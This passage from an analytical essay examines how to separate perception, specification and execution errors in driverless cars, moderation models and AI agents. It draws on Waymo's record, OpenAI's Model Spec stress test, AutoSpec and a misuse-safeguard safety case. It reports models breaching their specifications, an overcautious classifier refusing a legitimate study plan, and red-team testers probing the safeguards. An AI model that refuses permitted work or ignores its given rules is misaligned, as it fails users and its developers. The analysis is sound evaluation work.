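Evidence about components stays valid through more changes than evidence from end-to-end tests. After retraining a detector, developers have to repeat its tests, but they can keep their proof about the controller and their measurements of the brakes. They can also concentrate component tests on difficult conditions. A lamp classifier can process 10,000 recorded buses at dusk in an afternoon, whereas a car might take years to encounter that many. If the system fails later, developers can look for the faulty part by checking which component broke its contract.

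These advantages depend on completely specifying the interfaces, where one component passes information to another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that software reporting a pedestrian also report how uncertain it is, how long the report stays valid and in which conditions it is reliable. If the interface contract covers only the label "pedestrian", the software can satisfy it with a correct label that arrives too late to be useful.

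The assumptions also have to be true. Li and colleagues describe them as a bridge between a proof about a model and a fact about the real system. For example, many statistical guarantees assume that the system will encounter the same mix of data on the road as in the developers' recordings. In the papers Li and colleagues surveyed, assumptions about sensing were often vague, and researchers rarely stated the ones they made about neural networks.

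A compositional argument also depends on the rule being correct. Developers can audit the rule, but an audit is in effect an end-to-end test of the rule with perfect perception.

### ScenicProver's direct comparison

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on simulated systems, with eight hours of testing for each. The paper's tool combines simulation results, machine-checked proofs and assumptions into a lower limit on the probability that a system meets its contract.

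One system was a simplified emergency brake that had to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It estimated the distance by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The researchers assumed that the radar was accurate if the car in front was at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser was accurate without rain or snow. They assumed nothing about the camera. The median is within 0.1 metres of the true distance if any two readings are, so they could prove the estimate accurate whenever the car in front was wide enough and there was no rain or snow. The proof covered 35% of the scenes, and the tool spent its simulation time on the rest.

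The other system was a drone that had to fly along a wall in wind without coming too close to the wall or the floor. Assumed guarantees about its sensors and its response to commands covered 53% of the scenes.

| | Scenes counted | Scenes simulated | Failures | Lower limit on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, tested everywhere | 3,594 | 3,594 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Braking, with trusted sensors | 5,519 | 3,643 | 197 | 94.59% |
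| Drone, tested everywhere | 1,752 | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with trusted components | 3,718 | 1,738 | 0 | 99.81% |

The limits have 99.8% confidence for braking and 99.9% for the drone.

For the drone, trusting the guarantees had the same effect as testing for longer. No simulated flight failed, and the compositional method also counted 1,980 unsimulated scenes as successes. The direct test would have taken about 17 hours to reach the same limit.

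Neither figure in the braking result comes from a pure end-to-end test, though the result looks more impressive because 15 minutes of testing with trusted sensors gave a higher limit than eight hours without them. The simulations counted a failure when the distance estimate was off by more than 0.1 metres, not when the car came too close. In both versions, the claim about the car's behaviour also relied on a proof and on an assumption that the brakes work at least 99% of the time.

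Judging by the run counts, the gain also seems to have little to do with saving time. In the scenes without sensor guarantees, 5.4% of the runs failed. If no runs failed in the trusted scenes, the test that covered both should have had about 128 failures, but it had 220. With 128, its lower limit would have been about 94.4%, almost the same as the compositional one. To account for the extra failures, about 7.5% of the runs in the trusted scenes would have to fail, a higher rate than in the scenes without guarantees.

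Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, and Vin and colleagues do not discuss the gap. The simulated sensors may not have met their guarantees, or the two tests may have handled some runs differently. The 94.59% figure is doubtful until someone finds the cause.

Even without this discrepancy, the experiment would show only how useful the assumptions are if trusted, not that they are true. The researchers assumed the sensor guarantees for the sake of the example and left the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

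The experiment weakens one practical objection to compositional arguments, that the proofs take a lot of work to write. The researchers took a long time to write the braking proofs by hand. For the drone, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used the rates for US drivers in 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles:

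| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no death or injury occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows for bad luck by requiring an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

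The required distance falls quickly if the cars are much safer than human drivers. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human injury rate would need to drive about 16 million miles to show that it was better, a tenth of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million in the table, but that figure requires that nobody dies, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. It compares its other crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

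| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo raised the human rate for crashes with any injury because people do not report about a third of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. This is strong evidence that the fleet has injured far fewer people than human drivers would have.

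The reductions vary by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities involved get little snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The figures also combine every software release so far. They measure how the fleet has performed, but a new release might be better or worse. Waymo therefore uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and later uses the crash data to check that process.

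### A good record with one broken rule

A fleet's crash statistics can look excellent even if it repeatedly breaks a particular rule, because they don't count violations that cause no collision. Waymo's recall filing on vehicles passing school buses reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's summary of the federal recall query.

Even if illegal passes of loading school buses sometimes injured a child, the injuries would be hard to notice in the total number of injury crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles at Waymo's injury-crash rate and makes 100 such passes. If one pass in 200 injured a child, the expected number of injury crashes would rise only from 67 to 67.5. The numbers of passes and injuries are invented, but any rare situation will have little effect on a rate per mile.

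High mileage can even be a reason for concern. When NHTSA began investigating a school-bus incident in October 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. Partly because of this mileage, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the violations continued after the recall.

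Two later recalls involve other faults that do not show up in the crash rates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. A test of the detector would have counted these cases as correct, while an end-to-end test on flooded roads could have exposed the failure. In the other recall, NHTSA describes cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo's crash comparison could not have detected this problem because it excludes freeways.

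Developers can avoid this blind spot by testing each important rule separately. For school buses, they would report how many loading buses the cars passed illegally per 1,000 encountered. They would need the same figure for human drivers to find out who breaks the rule more often.

### Using the parts to predict the test

Developers can also combine the two kinds of evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post by someone who co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock, recommends asking how far driving the car raises the confidence developers already had. Developers do not start from complete ignorance, because nobody would build an autonomous car without taking many precautions.

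Suppose component evidence makes it 90% likely that a car passes only 1 loading bus in 10,000, but leaves a 10% chance that an unknown fault raises the rate to 1 in 100. The car then completes 300 test encounters without a failure. The chance of this is 97% at the lower rate but 5% at the higher one, so the developers can be about 99.4% confident in the lower rate. From the test alone, they could conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 100.

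The result depends on how confident they were before the test. If they had been only 50% confident, they would now be 95% confident. The example also leaves out faults of intermediate size. A fault that caused one failure per 1,000 encounters would go undetected in this test 74% of the time.

A more demanding approach is to use the component evidence to predict the result of the test:

1. Before the test, add the limits on perception, specification and execution errors to get an upper limit on wrong actions (p + s + e).
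2. Choose the number of encounters, and decide how many failures would contradict the prediction.
3. Run the test on new encounters, and have a panel judge what the car should have done without consulting the rule.
4. Trace every failure to its source by component substitution. If there are more failures than predicted, look for a source that the component argument missed.
5. Repair the fault, revise the argument and test the new prediction on fresh encounters.

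*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a similar exchange, in which engineers use failures found by testing to correct their proofs. In the ScenicProver braking simulations, for example, the extra failures in the direct test are a reason to check the sensor guarantees, which the compositional method assumed.

### A worked example

Suppose developers have limited wrong actions to 20 in 10,000 school bus encounters and plan a test of 5,000 encounters. They should see about 10 failures at most. They decide in advance that 16 or more will count as a mismatch, because a car that averages 10 failures per test would reach 16 less than 5% of the time.

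The test produces 24 failures. If the prediction were right, the chance of this would be about 1 in 8,000. Investigators then trace each failure:

| Source of the failure | Predicted limit | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misread the bus or its lamps | 5 | 5 |
| The rule gave the wrong verdict | 4 | 3 |
| The car did not carry out the verdict | 1 | 1 |
| The correct value reached the rule too late | Not considered | 15 |
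| Total | 10 | 24 |

All 15 unexpected failures happened on streets crowded with children, where the car's computer took longer to process the scene. The classifier recognised the bus, but only after the planning software had decided to drive on. Under the formulas, these are perception errors because the rule used an out-of-date value. Neither component test revealed them, because the classifier's testers used recorded images and set no time limit, and the planner's testers supplied up-to-date values.

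The developers set a limit on the delay, add a faster computer and make the car stop if a value arrives late, because retraining the classifier would not help. They must then measure the delay and check that the new stopping rule does not cause too many needless stops. They can keep their evidence about the classifier's accuracy and the brakes, but they need a new end-to-end test.

In 5,000 fresh encounters, the repaired car fails 9 times, which fits the prediction. By itself, this test would support an upper limit of 31 failures in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The component evidence supports the tighter limit of 20 in 10,000, and the test gives some reason to believe that no large source of error is missing from the component argument.

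The test could still miss smaller sources of failure. If the true average were 20 failures per test instead of 10, the test would reach the threshold of 16 about 84% of the time, but with a true average of 12 it would do so only about 16% of the time. The component limits may also be too high. If the known sources cause only 4 failures, an unknown one could cause another 6 without pushing the total above the prediction. Investigators should therefore trace every failure, even when the total is below the threshold.

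A result far below the developers' best estimate also needs an explanation. The test may have contained too few difficult encounters, perception and specification errors may have cancelled each other out, or the panel may have judged the car by its written rule after all.

No practical test can check the final prediction for very rare failures, such as one crash in a billion hours, but developers can check intermediate predictions. For example, the earlier bound for a stopped car treats missed frames as independent. Under that assumption, a detector that misses 5% of frames should miss all three frames in about 1 of every 8,000 groups of three. If recordings showed this happening in 1 group out of 100, developers would know the assumption was wrong without waiting for a crash.

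## When one model reads the rule and applies it

In the worked example, investigators could trace the late values because the classifier passed a recorded value to the planning software. Many language models leave no such record. A company can paste its moderation policy and a post into a model's prompt, and the model replies "remove". Developers can also train a model on a policy so that it follows the rules without seeing them in its prompt. Either way, a single program interprets the rule, judges whether its concepts apply and gives the answer.

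### The argument that the distinction fails

Suppose a policy says "remove threats, unless the author quotes the threat to condemn it". A woman quotes a threat she has received and condemns it, and the model removes her post. It may have missed that she was quoting someone, or it may have recognised the quotation and ignored the exception. The argument that these are not really different errors goes as follows:

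1. A perception error is a difference between c(x), the correct concept values, and ĉ(x), the system's values.
2. In a driverless car, ĉ(x) is whatever passes from the perception software to the planning software.
3. A language model has no such interface. Its internal calculations may contain information about the quotation, but nothing marks any of it as the value that the rule received.
4. An investigator therefore cannot compare ĉ(x) with c(x), or correct it and rerun the rule.
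5. So no fact settles whether the model misread the post or misapplied the policy.

Using one model to read and apply the rule removes, at most, the line between perception errors and execution errors. The definition of a specification error, R(c(x)) ≠ H(x), does not contain ĉ(x), so a person can check for one by applying the policy to the post by hand, using correct concept values, and comparing the result with what a panel thinks should happen. If the policy had no exception for quotations, that would be a specification error however the model worked.

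Let m be the share of cases in which the model's answer differs from R(c(x)). As with the earlier bound, P(wrong answer) ≤ m + s. Developers can no longer split m into misread cases and misapplied rules, but they can still tell whether the model or the policy is failing.

Even that depends on the policy having a definite verdict. R is now a text instead of a program, and where competent readers interpret it differently, neither R(c(x)) nor s has a settled value.

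### Asking for the concept judgements separately

One reply is that the developer can build the missing interface by asking the model whether the post contains a threat and whether the author is condemning the threat, then using ordinary code to apply the rule to the answers. The original definitions then apply in full.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), models label each conversation twice, once for harmful intent and once for harmful content. A request for a defamatory message about a coworker has harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who means no harm may still receive harmful content, for example in a summary of an abusive forum thread. Each company can then decide which combinations of labels to block.

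Asking about each rule separately can change a model's answers, though. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models which rules of a policy a conversation had violated. The models either read the whole policy or judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted for them. Judging one rule at a time raised the average score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to apply written policies, from 23.6% to 52.4%, so much of its difficulty was in handling the whole policy at once. GPT-5.5's average rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%, and its score on the simplest policies fell from 70.7% to 64.5%.

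Using separate questions to explain a decision the model has already made is even harder. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it always had to pick a side and about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

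This evidence is indirect, because ranking values is different from recognising a quotation. But it gives reason to doubt that a model's later answer, "yes, she was quoting", reflects the judgement behind the removal. Developers can safely treat such an answer as ĉ(x) only if the rule uses it.

A separate classifier for each concept meets that condition, because its output is the rule's input. But developers need one for every concept in the policy. If the classifier is itself a language model reading a long definition, the same problem arises inside it.

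Developers may want a model to show less of its reasoning so that it runs faster. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a moderation model that compresses its analysis of the user's intent and the policy into about ten internal states instead of writing it out. The model ran about 11 times as fast as one that wrote out its reasoning. It still outputs the number of any rule it flags as violated, which an auditor can check.

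### Changing only the policy or only the case

Investigators can also learn a lot without seeing any intermediate step, by changing one part of the input and running the model again. For the woman's post, they could try these changes:

| Change | What it suggests if the model now keeps the post |
|---|---|
| State in the prompt that the author is quoting the threat to condemn it | The model had misread the post |
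| Reword the post to make the quotation obvious | The model had misread the post |
| Move the exception to the beginning of the policy | The model had overlooked or misapplied the exception |
| Delete the rule about threats | The rule was causing the removal |

The change in the top row is component substitution done by adding a sentence. The added sentence could also change the model's output for an unrelated reason, so investigators should try an irrelevant sentence as a control and repeat each run several times.

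Li and colleagues took a large set of conversations that violated a policy and removed only the rules those conversations broke, so the correct answer became "safe". The verdict switched to "safe" in 64% of cases for the small model Qwen3-4B and in 82% for a version that reasons in writing, but in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply user-written policies. DynaGuard apparently often relied on what it had been trained to treat as unsafe rather than on the rules it was given.

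A high switching rate is weaker evidence that a model follows the text, because a model that calls almost everything safe will also score well if the count includes conversations it had never flagged. Qwen3-4B detected violations poorly even with the full policy, with an F1 of 26.9%.

The order of the rules should not matter either, but when Li and colleagues shuffled them, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

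A model can also obey a rule by coincidence, because it would have done the same thing without the rule. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on coding tasks with rules on topics such as workflow and output format. They reran tasks without a rule to find out what models did by default, and used reviewers' labels where those runs were inconclusive. The models followed 72–86% of all rules, but only 66–79% of those that went against their defaults. A safety case that cites the figures for all rules would overstate how well the written rules control the models.

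Testers can also keep the policy fixed and change the case. *SafePyramid* reports that models often react to keywords. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had only reported or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. This is a perception error under the definitions, because the model assigns the wrong value to the concept "the chatbot endorses this". Testers could measure it with pairs of conversations that differ only in who makes the claim.

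### A stress test of OpenAI's specification

AI companies also write specifications for how their general-purpose models should behave. These contain broad principles as well as specific rules, so their parts can conflict in ways that a rule about school buses cannot.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats.

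The study generated over 300,000 scenarios and collected replies from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how strongly each reply favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The spread of these scores measured how much the models disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues then checked samples of replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification publicly available at the time. Three judging models read the whole document and rated each reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply counted as a breach if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. By this standard, all five models breached their own specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

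The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of replies and o3 to 36%. If one judge's objection were enough to count as a breach, the share of replies counted as breaches would rise from 9.7% to 49.4%.

Some of the judges' disagreements came from the specification's text. One parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 found no false statements in it and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the omission itself a breach of the requirement to be factual. The specification did not settle whether leaving out well-established science counts as inaccurate.

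### When every model breaches the rule

If five models give very different replies and all of them breach the specification, perhaps no acceptable reply exists. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could help research but could also cause harm. Refusing breaks the instruction to assume users have good intentions, and answering breaks the safety principles. Here R(c(x)) is undefined, because the specification rules out every reply.

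Independent mistakes would rarely produce this pattern. If each model breached the specification in 20% of cases at random, all five would do so together in about 0.03%. But models from one company are not independent, any more than two sensors in the same fog are. Several other explanations are possible:

- **Shared training.** All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification told them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and it contained a similar example in which the model should comply. The models hardly disagreed here, so a habit they all learned in training is at least as plausible as a contradiction in the text.
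- **Extreme replies.** The models may disagree because some lean far towards one value and others far towards its rival. Both extremes could break a rule while a moderate reply, which no model gave, would have complied.
- **The judges.** They may share a reading of the specification that is stricter than its authors intended.

To find out whether the models or the specification is at fault, a person can try to write a reply that complies with every principle. If they succeed, the models were at fault. If every attempt breaks some principle, and the judges cite different principles for different replies, the specification probably contradicts itself. Its writers can then revise the passage and rerun the same scenarios.

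The stress test can also reveal gaps in the specification. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every reply because the specification did not distinguish between a bare refusal and one that offered safer alternatives.

But like Meta's precision figure, the test cannot detect a clear rule that is wrong, because the judges apply the written rules. The 9.7% is therefore not an estimate of s. It is also unlikely to be typical of ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to force difficult choices.

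### Patching definitions where models disagree

Developers can use disagreement between models to repair a policy as well as to test it. At Cisco, Berlin and Swanda replaced one-paragraph definitions of categories such as harassment with detailed documents containing criteria, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Models from different companies apply the document to real conversations. When they disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a particular passage and drafts a revision. A person decides whether to accept it, and the models then repeat the test.

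On conversations not used in the revisions, pairs of models using the short definitions disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long documents, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for the stronger models, and the largest reduction was 57-fold. The long documents settled questions such as whether insults aimed at the AI count as harassment.

Given the same text, the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed about ten times as often as the stronger models, which suggests that the problem lies in the model rather than the definition. Before adding another clause, developers should check whether the text already answers the question.

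Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies because models from the same family share biases, which makes their agreement weak evidence that a definition is clear. Even models from different companies would agree on how to apply a precise but misguided definition, such as one that wrongly excluded threats against politicians. Someone responsible for the policy still has to decide whether each ruling serves the policy's purpose.

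### Can AutoSpec blame the wrong part?

AI agents are language models that can run code or operate other tools. Some work under rules made of yes-or-no checks, such as whether a script makes a network call. AutoSpec, a system by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, repairs such rules automatically:

1. It applies the current rules to recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.
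2. It collects the false positives (safe runs that the rules flag) and the false negatives (unsafe runs that they miss).
3. A logic-learning program finds the checks that best separate these two groups.
4. AutoSpec tries edits to the rules, such as adding an exception or another trigger.
5. It keeps the edit that most improves F1 and repeats the process.

F1 rose from 0.70 with expert-written rules to 0.98 for agents that run code, and from 0.49 to 0.93 for simulated household robots. Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out runs, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in that dataset. In a separate test that used 70% of the runs for learning and the other 30% for testing, F1 was 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots.

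AutoSpec's running example contains a perception error. A rule flags scripts that make network calls. One dangerous script sends stolen credentials out through a second program, and the network check misses the call. AutoSpec adds a trigger for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside host. But the original rule would have caught the script if the check had detected the call. The new trigger catches this script, but the check still misses other network calls made the same way.

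Such an edit can also create a specification error. In another of the paper's examples, a rule blocks destructive commands unless they affect only temporary files. The check for destructive commands misses deletions made with a Python function called `shutil.rmtree`, so AutoSpec adds "or uses `shutil.rmtree`" to the rule. The exception for temporary files does not cover this addition:

| What the script deletes with `shutil.rmtree` | Intended verdict | After editing the rule | After repairing the check |
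|---|---|---|---|
| A user's documents | Block | Block | Block |
| Temporary files | Allow | Block | Allow |

AutoSpec would detect the new false positive only if the labelled runs included a script like the one in the bottom row.

It makes these mistakes because it assumes the results of the checks are correct. Ma and colleagues suggest that any errors remaining at the end show where the system needs a new check. In both examples, though, the edit makes the error disappear, so nobody has a reason to look at the faulty check. Reviewers could prevent this by using component substitution on each misclassified run before accepting an edit. Editing the rule may still be a sensible stopgap, as long as the record gives the real cause.

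### What failure categories reveal

Benchmarks for agents sort failures in other ways. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleTrek*, gave agents 240 tasks in areas such as tax, procurement and games. The agents had to find the relevant facts in one set of files and the rules in another. For the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, the researchers classified each failed run by its earliest decisive error. Their four categories correspond only roughly to the errors defined here:

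| Category | What went wrong | Closest type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The agent missed relevant evidence | Perception error |
| Rule selection | It had the evidence but chose the wrong rules | Execution error |
| Reasoning | It applied the rules incorrectly | Either |
| Final synthesis | It gave the wrong output at the end | Execution error |

A reasoning error can be either a perception error or a specification error, because an agent may deduce a concept's value instead of looking it up. In one game, a protective ward disappeared after its first use. Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule but still treated the used ward as active, so it gave a concept the wrong value.

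Rule selection accounted for 54.9% of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures. Yet when Yuan and colleagues supplied the correct rules, its score rose only from 55.3 to 60.4 out of 100, about a ninth of the missing points. Across seven models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 8.2 points. Many runs that began with the wrong rules would probably have failed later anyway. Classifying failures by their earliest error therefore does not show how much fixing that error would help. Supplying the correct rules, a form of component substitution, measures this directly.

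Huang and colleagues instead classify failures by what the rule required. In 77% of failures the model did too little, such as skipping a required step, and in 21% it did something forbidden or exceeded a limit. The gap is mostly because the tasks contained over three times as many chances to do too little; the failure rates were similar, at 23.8% and 20.8%. Misreading the situation or misapplying the rule could cause either kind of failure, so these categories are not enough to choose a repair.

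The figures also depend on the judge. A language model took part in 87% of the verdicts in *Harness-IF*, and when a different judge was tried on a sample, the two judges agreed only 62% of the time. Neither benchmark measures specification errors, because both treat the written rules as correct.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer might argue that an AI assistant will not help people cause large-scale harm. The assistant is trained to follow a written constitution that forbids such help. One classifier screens each request, and another examines the request and reply together. The top claim is that, with these and other safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk above a set threshold.

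In the safety case, hired testers try to obtain help with a set of harmful requests, and the developer measures how much effort this takes. A mathematical model then estimates how much the safeguards reduce the risk. This is mostly an end-to-end test, although the developer evaluates some safeguards, such as account bans, separately. The safety case does not give each classifier its own error rate.

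Several of the supporting claims concern either what the policy should forbid or how well the classifiers and the assistant's training enforce it:

| Claim | Mainly concerns | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only one route to harm could push the risk above the threshold | Policy | Expert assessment of the assistant's abilities |
| The test requests represent what people seeking that harm would ask | Policy | Expert judgement |
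| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | Classifiers and training | A comparison of the two versions |
| The testers are more capable than the people of concern | Classifiers and training | The testers' skills, resources and pay |
| The safeguards will remain in place and effective | Classifiers and training | The developer's commitments and continued testing |

The claims about the policy rest mainly on expert judgement. There is no separate claim that the constitution forbids the right things, but the test partly checks this. Testers succeed if they get harmful help, whether because the classifiers missed a forbidden request or because the policy never forbade it. The test can therefore expose a policy that is too permissive, as long as the experts choose the requests without relying on the policy.

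The right repair depends on which of these happened. In the example, the developer adds successful attempts to the training data for the assistant and the classifiers. That suits a classifier that missed a forbidden request. But if the written policy allowed the request, the developer should revise the policy before retraining. Otherwise, retraining makes the classifier stricter than its policy, and reviewers who later label requests by the written text would count its useful refusals as false positives.

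The top claim concerns only harm, so a policy that forbids too much would not threaten it. In their stress test, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused to give a user a study plan for synthetic biology, which they attributed to an overcautious classifier. The refusal came from a perception error if the policy allows such plans, or from a specification error if the policy forbids all help with synthetic biology. The developer would need another claim, with its own test, to show that the assistant still answers legitimate requests.
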